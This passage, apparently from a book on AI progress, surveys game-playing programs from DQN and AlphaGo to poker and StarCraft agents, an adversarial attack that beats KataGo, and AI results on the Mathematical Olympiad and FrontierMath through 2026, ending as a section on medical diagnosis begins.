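Mnih and colleagues began with seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Their program, a deep Q-network or DQN, received the picture on the screen, the score and a set of possible actions. It had to discover for itself that a certain patch of dots was a ball. It worked as follows:

1. It took the last four screens it had looked at, reduced to 84 by 84 grey dots, so that it could see movement.
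2. A neural network estimated how many future points each action would lead to, counting distant points slightly less than immediate ones.
3. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes a random one, which let it discover better moves.
4. It stored what happened and trained the network on a random sample of stored moments. Successive screens are so alike that training on them in order could make the learning unstable.

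The network learned by making each estimate agree with the next one. If an action earns a reward r and leads to a new situation, its estimate should equal

r + γ × (the highest estimate in the new situation)

where γ, the discount for delay, was 0.99 in a later version. Suppose the network gives "move left" a value of 5, the move earns 1 point, and the best action afterwards has a value of 6. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so training raises the estimate of 5 towards 6.94. Over millions of such corrections, the value of a distant reward spreads back to the actions that made it possible.

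In 2015 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, applied an improved version of DQN to 49 games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball destroyed the wall from behind. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, called DQN the first demonstration of "a general purpose learning agent" of its kind. They hoped that similar methods would one day plan a user's backpacking trip and lead to discoveries in climate science, physics and medicine.

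### The "human-level" score

The title of the 2015 paper depended on a formula that put every game on the same scale:

Score = 100 × (program − random play) / (human − random play)

The formula gives random button-pressing a score of 0 and a professional games tester a score of 100. Mnih and colleagues counted 75 or more as human-level, and DQN reached this in 29 of the 49 games. The table applies the same formula to their 2013 results, with an expert player in place of the tester.

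| Game | Random play | Program | Human | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The program's average is 143%, which suggests that it outperformed the human expert, but it lost to the expert on four of the seven games. The median is 53%. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which describes the benchmark DeepMind used, reports a similar case, in which one learning method looked far better than its rivals on average entirely because of a single game. Counting the games above 75% avoids this distortion but doesn't measure how badly the program did on the rest. In 2015 DQN scored almost nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, in which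 the player must complete a long series of steps before earning any points.

The tester had practised each game for about two hours, whereas DQN had the equivalent of 38 days of play. DQN also trained a separate network for each game, so no single trained program could play all 49. The method was general in that its design and settings stayed the same across games, though the team had chosen those settings by trying them on five of the games.

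A games tester also scores far below the best human players. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde applied the same formula to world records and got a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a successor to DQN, had a median of about 200% against the tester but only 4.2% when the world records counted as 100%. Part of the gap came from the time limit, because some record holders had played for hours and Rainbow's games stopped after 30 minutes. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the tester's baseline on all 57 games of a standard set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) nevertheless argues that such programs were far from superhuman, and proposes world records as the standard.

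High scores also misrepresented what the programs had learned. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle with the ball, and a program can learn to follow the paddle instead of the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made the opponent stand still after each return, which should make the game easier. They altered other games in similar ways, for example by stopping the traffic in a road-crossing game. On 15 altered games, people who had learned the originals did better on 13, while even the most adaptable of the standard programs lost more than half its score on 10. These figures exaggerate how often the programs fail, since the researchers chose alterations that had already troubled most of the programs. But a player who understood the road-crossing game would not need new training once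 the cars had stopped.

Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, also objected that everyone knows the Atari games in advance and can tune a program to them. He had helped to design a competition in which programs play ten games that the programmers have never seen. This is a better test of generality, though all the games were fairly simple arcade games.

### How AlphaGo worked

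In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They try to surround territory, and they capture stones by surrounding them completely. Deep Blue's approach did not suit Go, because a typical position has a few hundred legal moves, compared with about 30 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for deciding who was ahead.

DeepMind's AlphaGo got around both difficulties with neural networks. The team prepared them in three stages:

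1. A policy network studied about 30 million positions from games between strong players on the internet and learned to predict the next move. It was right 57% of the time.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.
3. A value network learned from the copy's self-play games to estimate the chance of winning from any position.

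During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had already improved Go programs considerably after 2006. It explores one line of play at a time and gives more attention to the lines that look promising. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

In slightly simplified form, AlphaGo's search scored each move as Q + cP/(1 + N), where Q is the average result so far of the lines that began with the move, P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. If c is 1, a move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.40 and nine tries scores 0.54. A move with Q = 0.45, P = 0.20 and one try scores 0.55, so the search tries it next, despite its lower average result. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result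 of a fast, rough playout to the end of the game, then updated Q for every move along the line. After many thousands of lines, it played the move it had tried most often.

The policy network thus served as a heuristic, and like other heuristics it could miss a brilliant move. This happened during AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in Seoul in March 2016. In the game AlphaGo lost, Lee found a move that the network had rated extremely unlikely, and AlphaGo replied badly for several turns. In the second game, AlphaGo had played a move that hardly any professional would have considered, and commentators came to admire it. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

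Simon had expected a computer chess champion thirty years too early, but forecasters expected success at Go too late. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at the game. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take ten years. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that specialists still expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. Togelius wrote in his chapter that the best programs were no match for good human players, but AlphaGo beat the European champion before he had finished revising it. Lee expected to lose at most one game to AlphaGo.

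The specialists had reason to be cautious, because Go programs had been stuck at the level of strong amateurs for years. They extrapolated from the methods they knew, and the combination of tree search with deep networks was new. Their error is only weak evidence that forecasts for other tasks were also too slow, since few other tasks let a program practise millions of times and have every attempt scored correctly.

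### AlphaZero and the word "general"

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from self-play, without the human games used to train earlier versions, and beat the version that had played Lee Sedol. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

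AlphaZero received the rules, which it used to look ahead and score finished games. Its designers also arranged its input as a grid like the board, gave it the approximate number of legal moves in a typical position, and stopped games that went on too long. It had no human games, opening library or piece values.

A single network took in a position and produced two outputs, a probability for each move (p) and an estimate of the result (v), from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. It started with random settings. In each practice game, the program ran 800 simulated lines per move and used them to produce better move probabilities (π) than the network's own. After the game, whose actual result was z, training reduced the quantity

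(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong result, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those found by the search. The third keeps the network's internal numbers (θ) from growing too large. As the network improved, so did the searches, which gave it better moves to learn from.

Silver and colleagues then played 100 games against a leading program in each game, with one minute per move:

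| Game | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (after 3 days' training) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Training took little time but used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to produce practice games, 44 million of them for chess. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero was far more selective. Silver and colleagues compared this selective search with the kind Shannon had proposed in 1950. AlphaZero also rediscovered the openings people play most often.

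Chess programmers objected to the conditions. The version of Stockfish used was a year old and had little memory for storing positions it had already analysed, and the fixed minute per move prevented it from saving time for difficult moves. DeepMind answered in 2018 with a match of 1,000 games at normal tournament speeds, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. This match settled the complaint about time and left little doubt that AlphaZero was the stronger program.

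"General" in the title means that the algorithm, the network design and nearly all the settings were the same for three games. A separate AlphaZero was trained for each game, so the chess version could not play shogi. All three are two-player board games with no hidden information and no element of chance. The psychologist Gary Marcus, as Canaan and colleagues report, objected that the program did not start from a blank slate, since people had supplied the rules and the idea of tree search, and that it could not adapt to a variation of a game without more training. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, did not have the rules to use in its search. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead, and did well at the same three games and at Atari games. This removed the rules from Marcus's examples of what people had supplied, but MuZero also needed new training for each game.

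### Hidden cards and private promises

In poker, players can't see one another's cards, so the value of a bet depends on what the opponents think it means. If a program bets only with good cards, its opponents will soon stop calling. It has to bluff in the right proportion, so searching for the single best move, as in chess, does not work.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. It learned its basic strategy by playing against itself. After each practice hand, the program works out how much better each alternative would have done and adds up these differences, called regrets, over many hands. If the totals are 30 for calling, 10 for raising and 0 for folding, it next calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. With two players, the average of these strategies approaches one that cannot lose in the long run, whatever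 the opponent does.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands of poker against four professionals and finished about $1.77 million ahead in play money. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt each hand twice, giving one professional the cards that Libratus held against another. Both sides started each hand with the same number of chips, which simplified the game. Each night Libratus analysed the bets it had handled worst and improved its strategy for them, somewhat as the Deep Blue team had adjusted its program between games.

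With more than two players, the guarantee against losing no longer holds. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus nevertheless beat professionals at six-player poker over 10,000 hands. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet), with a standard error of 0.025. This is a good rate for a professional, but the margin was only just statistically significant. The chips were again reset after every hand, so Pluribus never faced an opponent with far more chips, as tournament players do.

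Diplomacy also involves conversation, as seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private before revealing their moves at the same time. Their agreements are not binding. In 2022 Meta's Cicero chose its moves by predicting what the other players would do, and used a language model to write messages that fitted its plans. It learned from about 40,000 human games as well as from self-play, because self-play alone can teach a program habits that people do not share.

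Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league against 82 people. Its average share of the points was 25.8%, about twice its opponents' average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Nobody said during a game that they suspected a program. The league allowed only five minutes of written negotiation per round, so the result does not show how Cicero would have done in long games between people who knew one another.

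### Dota and StarCraft

Fast video games combine hidden information with thousands of quick decisions. Canaan and colleagues quote an estimate that StarCraft has about 10<sup>50</sup> possible actions at each of 36,000 decision points in a game, compared with 300 actions at each of 200 decision points in Go.

In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one hero. In 2018 OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat a team of strong semi-professionals but lost to professionals at the year's main tournament. In April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, in a test that *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls OpenAI Arena. The program won 99.4% of its competitive games, although one team beat it ten times in a row.

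OpenAI had removed some parts of Dota for earlier matches, including a powerful monster that teams often fight over. It later restored most of them, but even against OG the players could choose from only 17 of more than 100 heroes. Each hero has its own abilities, which interact with those of the others, so the limit left out much of what professionals have to know.

In StarCraft II, each player builds a base, gathers resources and directs an army, and can see only the parts of the map near their own forces. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in matches that DeepMind revealed in January 2019. All the games took place on one map, and both sides played Protoss, one of StarCraft's three races, though TLO normally played another. AlphaStar then lost a live game to MaNa.

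### What makes a contest unfair

By then players were complaining about more than the simplified rules. Canaan and colleagues sorted such complaints into seven kinds of fairness:

- Input: whether both sides get the same information in the same form.
- Output: whether they can do the same things with the same speed and precision.
- Experience: whether they have spent the same time playing.
- Knowledge: whether they can use the same material prepared by others, such as libraries of openings.
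- Computation: whether they have similar computing power, however one measures that in a brain.
- Psychology: whether both can become tired or afraid.
- Common sense: whether both know such things as that fire is dangerous and coins are worth collecting.

In its first ten games, AlphaStar could observe every visible part of the map at once, whereas a human player sees one screenful and has to move the camera to look elsewhere. For the live game, DeepMind made AlphaStar move a camera too, and it lost. The loss suggests the wider view had helped, but it was only one game, and the new version had trained for only about a week.

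The dispute about output concerned speed. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, which DeepMind pointed out was fewer than either professional, but it briefly exceeded 1,500 a minute in battles. Many of a professional's clicks are repetitions, while nearly all of AlphaStar's served a purpose and were precisely placed. It could therefore control several groups of soldiers at once in a way that no person could, and win battles that a human player with the same army would have lost. This made the games a poor test of whether it had better strategic judgement than MaNa.

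OpenAI Five raised similar questions. Its reaction time of about 200 milliseconds was roughly human, but it received the health and strength of every visible unit as numbers, while a person would have to click on each unit to see them.

Some of the seven differences favour people, above all common sense, and some are hard to call unfair. When one person knows more openings than another or stays calmer, we call it skill. No one thought AlphaGo's win would have meant more if a robot arm had placed the stones. Canaan and colleagues conclude that winning at one game can never show that a program is as intelligent as a person, and that no contest can be completely fair unless the program is, in effect, a human being. Programs that play one game superbly but cannot play another support the first conclusion well. The second is true but matters less, because a contest does not have to be fair in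 every respect to answer a particular question. For example, equalising the view and the speed may be enough to find out whether a person or a program plans better in StarCraft.

They add that unequal contests still have value. After a program has won with an advantage, researchers often try to win without it, and abilities that are unfair in a game may be what a practical problem needs. AlphaStar is an example of the first point. Its original result had depended partly on superhuman clicking, but later in 2019 a new version used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Playing anonymously online, it reached Grandmaster level, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

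Volz and Naujoks (2020) argue in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* that even a fair win by a program such as AlphaStar is little evidence of where else its methods would work. Such programs combine several methods and cost so much to train that usually only one of each exists, so other researchers can't vary the parts to learn which ones mattered.

### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

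KataGo, a free program that learns Go in much the same way as AlphaZero, is far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. Their first attack relied on a technicality in the scoring rules that computers use, and Go players objected that its wins would not count in a normal game. A later attack did not rely on that technicality and won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

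The program that attacked KataGo did not play Go well by ordinary standards. It led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save the stones. A decent human player would have noticed the danger. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, which suggests that KataGo was not the only program with this fault.

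People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games in early 2023 without help from a computer. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points below the program should win about one game in 317, and the gap between Pelrine and the program was probably larger. As in Levy's matches, ratings were a poor guide to the result against a player who had studied the program's weaknesses.

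The fault has been hard to repair. KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness persisted. In 2024 Tom Tseng and other members of the group tested three defences: training on prepared positions of this kind, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won about nine games in ten against the first defence and about four in five against each of the others.

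KataGo would beat any professional who played normally, so it is superhuman in that sense, but not in the sense that no person can beat it or that it understands everything about Go that a good player does. Whether Atari programs counted as superhuman had depended on whether they were compared with a games tester or a record holder. KataGo was compared with the best Go players in the world, yet an amateur who was looking for a mistake still beat it. It had played millions of opponents in self-play, but they were all versions of itself and had the same blind spot.

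## Olympiad medals and mathematics benchmarks, 2019 to 2026

KataGo could learn from millions of games because the rules of Go determine who has won. In mathematics, a proof checker can similarly determine whether a proof is correct. In 2019 a group of researchers proposed a public test that relied on proof checking and used problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students.

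IMO contestants attempt six problems over two days, three in each 4.5-hour session. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42, and the answers must be full proofs. The problems need only school mathematics but are very hard. Google DeepMind (2024) notes that some students train for thousands of hours and that many Fields Medal winners competed when they were young.

Olympiad problems are new each year, so a program tested promptly can't have learned the answers. Hundreds of strong students attempt the same problems, and the medals provide ready-made thresholds for comparison. The organisers set the gold threshold after marking so that roughly one student in twelve reaches it, which means it varies with the difficulty of the problems. It was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

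### The IMO Grand Challenge

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, announced the challenge on a Lean forum in September 2019 ("glory" was the first reward he listed when someone asked what the winner would get). The aim was to build an AI that could win a gold medal. The IMO Grand Challenge page proposed these rules:

- The program receives each problem as a statement in Lean and must return a proof in Lean.
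- Lean must be able to check the proof within ten minutes, and there is no partial credit.
- The program has 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, with unlimited computing power.
- Its developers must release it as open source before the first day, and it can't use the internet.

The first rule removed any argument about marking, but not about how to state the problems in Lean. If a problem asks for all the numbers with some property, a statement that includes the answer leaves only the proof to find. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) insisted that all entrants working in Lean use the same statements, because otherwise nobody could compare their results.

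Programs were far from being able to win an Olympiad medal. De Moura told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that if Lean entered that year's contest, "we'd probably get a zero".

### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of AI, disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance. In late 2021 they looked for a question on which their forecasts differed, and settled on the olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's estimate of the chance of a gold medal as 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%. To count, an AI had to exist before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 and be able to win gold in it under the challenge's time limits. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4% and wrote a rule for deciding which problem that was.

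Yudkowsky and Christiano bet "epistemic credit" instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome only a slightly higher probability than Yudkowsky had.

Christiano also stated in advance what he would infer from a gold medal. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would learn little from it about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. Simon had given his predictions a date but had not said how much their success or failure should change anyone's mind.

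The terms were still not fully settled. Yudkowsky wanted to ignore the open-source rule, and he had once spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which is after the 2025 contest. Commenters on the post also doubted that gold was a good measure. One pointed out that a program with special methods for geometry and certain kinds of equation might have scored 35 points in 2015 while being far from able to solve that year's hardest problem.

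### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Geometry turned out to suit machines. In January 2024 DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which combined a program that deduces facts by fixed rules with a language model that suggests additions to the figure. Suppose AlphaGeometry has to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. If the deduction program gets stuck, the language model may suggest marking D, the midpoint of BC. The sides of triangle ABD equal those of triangle ACD, so their angles match, and the deduction program can finish the proof.

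AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems, close to the 25.9 expected of an average gold medallist. Within a few months, other researchers raised the score to 27 by adding Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s. They also found that symbolic methods could rival silver medallists without a language model. The comparison with medallists was therefore weak evidence of general mathematical skill.

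AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for other kinds of problem, treated proving a theorem in Lean as a game. The position is the list of goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, an instruction that replaces a goal with simpler ones or completes it. For example, a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n could run as follows:

1. One tactic splits the goal into two cases, n even and n odd.
2. If n = 2k, then n² + n = 2(2k² + k), which is even. This completes the first case.
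3. If n = 2k + 1, then n² + n = 2(2k² + 3k + 1), which is also even. No goals remain, so the proof is finished.

A neural network suggested tactics and estimated how close each position was to a finished proof, and a tree search like AlphaZero's explored the most promising options. When a tactic split a goal into parts, the program had to prove all of them, so an attempt failed if any part was unprovable. Lean checked the finished proofs, and the network then trained on them.

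Unlike AlphaZero, which could produce its own practice games, AlphaProof needed a supply of theorems to prove, and few existed in Lean. According to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to turn about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inexact, but AlphaProof could still practice by trying to prove or disprove them.

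At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five students solved. A new version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Together the programs scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) names the markers as Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems.

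AlphaProof worked under much easier conditions than a student does. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days of computing. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variations of the question and trained on them before returning to the original. The proofs were correct beyond reasonable doubt, and "silver-medal standard" accurately described the score, but a student with 4.5 hours for three problems could not have worked this way.

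### Gold-level scores in 2025

A year later OpenAI and DeepMind met the time limit without using Lean. Both used large language models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Wei's conditions: two sessions of 4.5 hours, the official problem statements, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language. Two days later DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

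The score was exactly the minimum for gold. Of the 630 students, 67 won gold, and five had full marks. But the result was better evidence of ability at other tasks than the 2024 result, because the companies described these as general-purpose models. According to Scientific American (2025), OpenAI's three-person team had wanted a model that could think for hours and deal with ambiguity, which would be useful far beyond mathematics. Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University who was also working at DeepMind, told Reuters, in comments reported by The Express Tribune, that AI might be less than a year from helping mathematicians solve open research problems. His forecast was good, since an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős ten months later.

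Much of the argument in 2025 was about who had marked the answers. The olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its proofs. It also announced its result soon after the closing ceremony, although the organisers had reportedly asked companies to wait a week so that the students would get the attention. OpenAI said the organiser it spoke to had asked it only to wait until the ceremony ended. In *gdm claims gold medal*, posted on the Grand Challenge's forum, Thaman (2025) praised DeepMind for waiting.

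The timing was a matter of courtesy and had no bearing on the mathematics. Independent marking mattered more, but OpenAI published its proofs, so anyone competent could look for mistakes. Outsiders could not check how the models had produced their proofs. Newser's *Teens Outsmart AI at Math Olympiad—but Not by Much* reports that the organisers could not confirm how much computing power or human help either company had used.

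Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who had won olympiad gold at 13, explained on social media why testing conditions matter. He imagined a team leader who gives students several days per problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, or lets them use textbooks and computers. The leader might have all six students work together and submit only their best solution, or quietly withdraw the team if it found no solution. Under such conditions, students who would not normally win bronze might win gold. Tao concluded that AI scores should be compared with one another or with students' scores only cautiously unless someone other than the competitors controls the conditions.

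DeepMind's 2024 result involved the first two of his changes. The 2025 results avoided both, but a model that explores many solutions in parallel somewhat resembles six students sharing a problem. This matters a great deal when judging whether the model is as good as a gold medallist, but less when judging whether a machine can solve such problems at all, because the number of attempts doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

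Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. The Grand Challenge's terms remained unmet because both models were proprietary and neither wrote its proofs in Lean. Harmonic, an American company, came closer with *Aristotle* (2025), which combined a search for Lean proofs with informal reasoning and a geometry solver, and also reported a gold-level result. But Harmonic had not released its system as open source before the contest. The people who set the challenge had assumed that a formal language would be the way to gold, but two general language models reached that level without one.

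### Full marks in 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), announced that their systems had scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to solve them within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human help and that the organisers marked the answers. Dolinar confirmed Huawei's score too, in a statement quoted by China.com's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题* (2026).

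These conditions addressed several of the complaints made in 2025, though not all of Tao's. Zhong (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌*, describes Huawei's entry as a system built for the contest that could use outside programs for algebra and drawing figures, whereas students have only pen, paper and drawing instruments. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 was the lightest model in its family. This suggests that full marks no longer required a company's largest model.

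Deedy Das, an American investor, then gave the problems to four other systems and reported that all four scored 42. His informal test is weaker evidence than the official marking, but the results agree. With several systems on full marks, the olympiad was saturated as a benchmark.

### FrontierMath

The research institute Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote and checked its 300 unpublished problems, which ranged from difficult undergraduate questions to the kind of exploratory problem a doctoral student might meet. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest problems might resist AI for several years.

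Each problem has one definite answer, often a very large number that nobody would guess. The model can run calculations before submitting a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point or none. This makes marking quick and objective, but a model can score without a proof, for example by calculating some small cases, spotting a pattern and assuming it continues.

OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, a fact that became widely known only in December 2024, when the company reported that its o3 model had scored about 25%. *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. OpenAI had access to nearly all the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI kept back for independent tests, and only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training on the ones it had. OpenAI had also run the o3 test itself. When Epoch later tested the released version of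 o3, it scored about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's tests may have used more computing power, better software around the model or a different set of problems.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI held with its results on problems Epoch had kept back. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had seen. On the original 300 problems, excluding ten public ones, it solved 52% of those whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On a newer and harder set, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those it had not. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are some evidence against cheating, but they can't rule out a smaller advantage from knowing what kinds of problem to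 practise.

Epoch added the newer set, Tier 4, in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the 50 problems for decades. The best system scored about 5% at launch.

| Date | System | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | Original | About 5% |
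| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | Original | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

These systems were not all tested under the same conditions. Epoch normally limits a model to a million tokens (pieces of text) per problem, but *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google's system had no such limit. Epoch entered the problems itself, so that the developers never saw them.

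The jump between May and June came partly from correcting the benchmark. OpenAI had noticed more mistakes than expected, so Epoch had two AI models look for errors and asked mathematicians to review what they found. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), 42% of all the problems needed attention. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If the stored answers to all 19 had been wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the original tier. The errors had made the models look worse than they were, and experts had missed these errors because few people could check the problems.

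Two of the remaining 43 problems are public, so Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 private ones. It also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026) quotes that problem's author, Jay Pantone, as saying that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. For this problem, at least, the score reflected the reasoning that the author wanted to test.

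### From set problems to research

Someone who attempts an olympiad or FrontierMath problem knows that another person has already solved it. A mathematician working on an open question may not know whether the statement is true, or whether anyone yet has the ideas to settle it. Mathematicians also have to choose which problems to work on, and the people who set an olympiad or benchmark have already done that part. A researcher quoted by Quanta in 2020 compared mathematics to choosing the best game and then finding the best move in it.

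The First Proof project tests systems on problems closer to research. Mathematicians supply questions they have solved but not published, and other specialists mark the proofs. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best system solved six of ten in June. By October the best system had solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra working alone had solved seven (First Proof, 2026).

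The October test also included a system built on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 was one of the four models that Das had credited with full marks at the olympiad, but all the system's submissions in October contained major errors. The two tests used the model in different ways, and Das's was informal, but the different results are a good reason not to treat a perfect olympiad score as evidence of research ability.

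Even the successful systems were weaker at explaining their solutions and crediting other people's work. The reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. In June several systems had solved one problem by adapting an earlier paper, and some solutions copied its phrases without citing it. Olympiad markers have no reason to check for missing citations, but mathematicians need to know where an idea came from.

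First Proof's questions still had known solutions, none longer than 12 pages. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead used 68 unsolved problems and required a proof or disproof of each in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra, which had nearly completed Tier 4, solved two of them.

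## Language models and the diagnosis of whole cases, 2022 to 2026

A medical licensing exam is more like an olympiad than a doctor's work, because each question includes the facts needed to answer it. Language models passed such exams early, and researchers then moved to tests that left more of the diagnosis to the model.

In late 2022, Google's Med-PaLM became the first model to pass MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. It scored 67.2%, and a pass takes about 60%. Within months its successor scored 86.5% (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, 2023). By 2025, researchers at Microsoft considered the multiple-choice benchmarks saturated (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). An exam question describes the patient in a paragraph and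 includes the right answer in a short list, so a high score shows that a model knows a lot of medicine, but not that it can work out what to ask a patient.

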